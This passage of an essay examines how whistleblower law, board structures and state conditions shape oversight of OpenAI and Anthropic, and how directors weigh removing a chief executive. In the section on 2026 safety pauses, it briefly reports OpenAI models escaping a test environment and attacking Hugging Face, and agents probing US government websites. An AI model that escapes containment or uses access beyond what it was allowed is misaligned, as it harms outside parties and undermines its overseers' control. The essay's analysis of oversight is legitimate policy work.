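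| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a supervisor | Internal channels or authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Attacks on reputation | Not mentioned | Only as harassment or blacklisting by an employer | Listed as a form of retaliation |

SB 53 also bars contracts that would stop covered employees from making these disclosures, so a California developer could not now use terms like OpenAI's old ones to block such a report. The largest developers must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send whoever makes a report monthly updates on the company's response. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

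The law would probably have done little for Coxon. He worked on pretraining, which may not count as managing safety risks. He made his statement on X, and the law does not cover disclosures to the public. He also resigned, so he had no dismissal to challenge, and he had not seen the kind of specific danger the law requires. Other California laws protect employees more broadly when they report that their employer has broken a law, but he did not allege that.

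The federal bill is wider and would cover some dangers that are not illegal, which would address the main complaint of the Right to Warn signatories. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with sponsors from both parties. An employee could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

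European rules give whistleblowers the most protection against reputational harm. The EU whistleblower directive lists harm to a person's reputation, "particularly in social media", among its examples of retaliation. Under its preamble, a whistleblower's motives should be irrelevant to whether they receive protection, so an EU court should not refuse protection because someone once took an effective altruist grant. Unlike SB 53, the directive also covers non-executive directors, but a complaint like the OpenAI board's would still have to concern a breach of EU law.

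But the directive covers only retaliation in a work-related context. An AI company that campaigned to brand a former employee a cultist could be liable, while a columnist, a rival engineer or a government adviser who did the same independently generally would not be. In the United States, a law that punished outsiders for such comments would very likely violate the constitutional right to free speech. Lawmakers can reduce the first two deterrents, retaliation and financial loss, far more easily than they can stop people from attributing a warning to a movement.

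## How oversight of AI companies changed after 2023

A director who tries to stop a chief executive runs some of the same risks as an employee who speaks out. By the end of 2023, directors at other AI companies had seen three members of OpenAI's board lose their seats after trying to remove its chief executive, and some commentators dismiss the attempt as the work of a cult. Later boards may have become more cautious or learned to prepare better. They may also have less power than OpenAI's old board had, in which case their courage matters less.

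### OpenAI's replacement directors

The first people to join OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's return knew more about running large organizations than about AI safety. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to fire Altman and kept his seat. Fortune (2023) described Summers as "hardly a Luddite or tech doomer". In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former senior executive at Sony; and Fidji Simo, head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined that June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

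Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Elon Musk's lawyers called as a witness in his lawsuit, said OpenAI's new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She was probably right, because the old board had included OpenAI's chief scientist and an AI policy researcher, and the new one at first had nobody comparable.

OpenAI later filled part of that gap. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in 2024 and now chairs its safety committee. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and then worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

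In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. The headline of a TechCrunch story reposted by Ammon News, *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), used "doomer," the same hostile label that critics had applied to the old board. But the foundation presented his concern about catastrophe as a reason to appoint him.

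Christiano's appointment shows that fear of AI does not keep someone off OpenAI's board. It is weaker evidence that the board will act on such fears, because he has only one vote and joined after a series of incidents had left the company needing to reassure people.

### The conditions set by Delaware and California

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit and her office represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change its proposal. Under the plan they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

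Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main conditions, and a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) adds several more:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.
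- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.
- Senior people from the company are available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of mission.

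The power to halt a release is probably the most useful of these. In 2023, OpenAI's directors removed a popular leader, and most of his staff threatened to follow him. A committee that delays one model gives employees much less reason to leave. Some might support a delay, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition called Pacing the Frontier.

The chair's right to information partly answers one of the old board's complaints. Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Kolter should not have to learn of launches that way. But if a chief executive misleads the company's directors, the chair will receive the same misleading account.

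The two boards also consist mostly of the same people. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors of the nonprofit, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance". But it means that if the nonprofit wanted to overrule the company's board, most of its directors would have to overrule a board they sit on. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman could count as an attempt to do so, but it failed within days and so does little to refute Weissman's claim.

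Both states wanted a second director to leave the company's board within a year. Christiano is only a non-voting observer there, so his appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition. But California's memorandum refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which, read literally, means someone who was already on its board in October 2025. Christiano was not.

The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI may also make it less independent. It received 26 percent of the company and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so halting a profitable release could shrink its endowment. OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked what would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

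Still, the attorneys general changed a plan that OpenAI's leaders wanted, while the 2023 board had been able to overrule the company's leaders for only five days. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, and its employees could not get around two state governments by taking jobs at Microsoft. The weakness of this oversight was that it relied on what OpenAI told the attorneys general, and the California memorandum expressly depends on that information being accurate.

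### Safety teams and the pauses of 2026

A safety committee can act only on problems reported to it, and OpenAI has reorganized the people most likely to find them. Campbell worked on the AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, including the risk that a few companies would control most of it. At the end of 2024, she learned that OpenAI was dissolving the team. The Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, closed the same year. OpenAI gave people the chance to find other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, so she left. She testified that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work, according to The Mendocino Voice.

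OpenAI wrote about safety much more in 2024 than in 2022. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted 64 uses of "safe" and related words in articles on the company's website in 2022 and 687 in 2024. The count reflects how OpenAI presented itself to the public, and it rose in the year that both teams closed.

A similar dispute arose in August 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and then added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that the leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputed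 that different senior staff were responsible for biological and cyber risks. Specialists may handle each risk better, but a committee may find it harder to learn about the combined risk.

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and said he had done so in discussion with board members and senior executives. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove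 her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

The dismissed employees denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. This is their side of a dispute, and they were defending their reputations. But if their colleagues believe that talking to outsiders or directors could get them fired, they will tell the committee less, whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

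OpenAI slowed down several times that year. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped training its most advanced models and moved resources toward safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It stopped again on 25 September after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) covers both pauses. Three days later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

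These decisions show that a leading AI company can stop for safety reasons without a fight over its leadership, but not that its board can make it stop. The news reports attribute the decisions to the company, and Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, so nobody had to overrule him. The safety committee may have pressed for the pauses in private, but there is no public evidence of that.

There appears to be no publicly known case since November 2023 of a leading AI company's board overruling or removing its chief executive on safety grounds. Directors may have feared repeating OpenAI's experience, but they may also have settled disagreements privately, or chief executives may have given them less cause to act. Few boards could have done it in any case. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace a board that tried to remove him.

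### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic tried a different way of making its board independent. In September 2023, two months before the firing at OpenAI, it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, they would elect a majority of the board within four years.

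Anthropic's trustees can therefore choose directors who care about the mission, but they do not run the company or dismiss its chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Like OpenAI, Anthropic needs its staff to stay and outside companies to supply computing power, so the trustees would have less power in practice than on paper, the same problem that defeated OpenAI's board.

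In 2023 Anthropic made its best-known promise, which was to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, even with the trust in place, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

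This argument has some merit, because a pause at Anthropic alone might achieve as little as closing OpenAI would have done after Microsoft offered jobs to its staff. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, so if all of them accept it, none will stop first. Anthropic also knew about competition when it made the promise. Committing in advance was meant to make it harder to continue when continuing looked attractive.

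In November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that the organizers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. Opponents of SB 1047 had portrayed the Center for AI Safety as part of the effective altruist network, but the center was now criticizing the company that officials described as that movement's creation.

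Weak promises were common in the industry even before Anthropic's change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have promised much more without inventing anything new. The scores measure written policies, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

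### When a director should act

A simple model shows how a public defeat could make later directors more cautious. Suppose a director is considering whether to try to remove a chief executive. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *B* the benefit if it does, *C* the cost if it fails, and *L* the added cost of being discredited after a failure. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)(*C* + *L*). Acting pays when

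*p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *C* + *L*)

The table assumes a benefit of 10 and a loss from failure of 5, in any unit. It shows how sure of success the director must be as the loss from being discredited rises.

| Added cost of being discredited (*L*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 71% |

A director who thinks she has a 45 percent chance of succeeding would act if *L* were 0 but not if it were 5. The benefit of success would have to double to 20 to bring the threshold back down to 33 percent.

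The events at OpenAI may also have changed directors' estimates of *p*. If WilmerHale was right that the old directors did not expect to destabilize the company, they probably thought their chance of success was high. Later directors know that staff and investors can reverse a board's decision. If they now expect to lose more often, they may be realistic rather than intimidated.

In this model, the prospect of being discredited deters people more when they are more likely to lose, regardless of how good their evidence is. A powerful board could therefore be more willing to act on a poor case than a weak board would be to act on an excellent one. Arguing that the charge of ideology discourages reckless interventions would require showing that reckless boards are also the ones that expect to lose.

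The model leaves out a good deal:

- **The director may be wrong about the chief executive.** Suppose she is 80 percent sure of her complaint, and that removing an innocent person would do as much harm as removing a guilty one would do good. The expected benefit falls from 10 to 6. The threshold is then 45 percent without *L* and about 63 percent with *L* at 5.
- **Preparation changes the odds.** Interviewing witnesses and winning over employees could raise *p*, but each conversation might warn the chief executive.
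- **Different people bear the costs and benefits.** The public gains most from a justified removal, while the director suffers the damage to her reputation. A selfish director would give *B* a low value. A public-spirited one might give *L* a high value, because her defeat could weaken later boards too.
- **Directors have other options.** They can order an inquiry, limit a chief executive's powers, delay a release or resign publicly.
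- **Inaction can also ruin a reputation.** A director who ignored a warning before a disaster might lose more than one who acted and failed.

Nobody has measured *L* for directors of AI companies, so the model cannot say how much more cautious they have become.

### Remedies tested against the 2023 failure

OpenAI's directors had two main problems in 2023. They had not checked much of their evidence, and their opponents could leave for Microsoft. Most proposed reforms would have helped with the first problem more than the second.

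| Remedy | Would it have improved the evidence? | Would it have reduced the pressure to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Yes | A little |
| Independent counsel | Yes, if the inquiry stayed secret | Somewhat |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Published reasons | No | Somewhat, if the evidence was good |
| Outside regulators | Yes, if they could inspect the company | Yes, if the rules also covered Microsoft |

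In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends a team inside the company that checks how well it manages risk and reports directly to the board instead of to senior executives. Such a team could have told the directors whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review. It could also have received Mira Murati's complaints, so Ilya Sutskever would not have had to collect screenshots and send them in a disappearing email. Schuett warns that executives can capture an audit team and that its value depends on its members' skill. He works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Toner and Tasha McCauley advised, but banks and most listed companies already use a similar arrangement. Seven of the 12 AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit.

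Independent lawyers could have interviewed the people Sutskever did not, such as Jason Kwon, the head of OpenAI's legal department. They could also have advised Toner when, by her account, a company lawyer pressured her. But WilmerHale's review after the crisis took about three months, and the directors would have had trouble hiding an inquiry that long from Altman. The directors could have suspended him during the inquiry, as Market Basket's board did with Arthur T. Demoulas in 2025, but that might have provoked the same revolt.

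A board can make an intervention look less like a plot by agreeing, while relations are still good, on what will trigger one. It might decide, for example, that any false statement to directors about a safety review leads to an outside inquiry. OpenAI's directors had no published rule requiring Altman to tell them about product launches, so people could argue over whether he should have told them about ChatGPT. But the triggers in most safety policies are based on a model's abilities and would not have covered a complaint about honesty. A company can also remove a trigger before anyone uses it, as Anthropic did.

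Publishing better reasons for firing Altman would have taken the directors little time, and Murati and Satya Nadella both asked for an explanation and did not get one. A few verified examples might have made it harder to attribute the firing to effective altruism. They might also have exposed Murati and invited a lawsuit, and employees would still have had shares to protect. Neither state's published conditions require OpenAI's safety committee to explain its decisions publicly, so a future halt could also begin without an explanation.

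Outside evaluators partly solve the problem of evidence. In September 2026 Altman promised to give them ongoing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues urged the committee to hold OpenAI to this promise, fearing that it would use their dismissal to justify limiting METR's access. Evaluators who work for several companies are harder to dismiss as allies of one faction. But if they need a company's permission, they can lose their access, and they have no power to stop a release.

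Government rules are the only remedy on the list that could have weakened Microsoft's offer. If a law had forbidden certain training without safeguards, OpenAI's researchers would have faced the same limits at Microsoft. Rules that cover every company would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country. Addressing competition between countries would require governments to agree, and Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

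But regulators can lose for the same reasons as boards. Brooksley Born had a legal mandate but could not get her questions answered because more powerful officials opposed her. A federal AI regulator in 2026 would have answered to a president who reached an agreement with China to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
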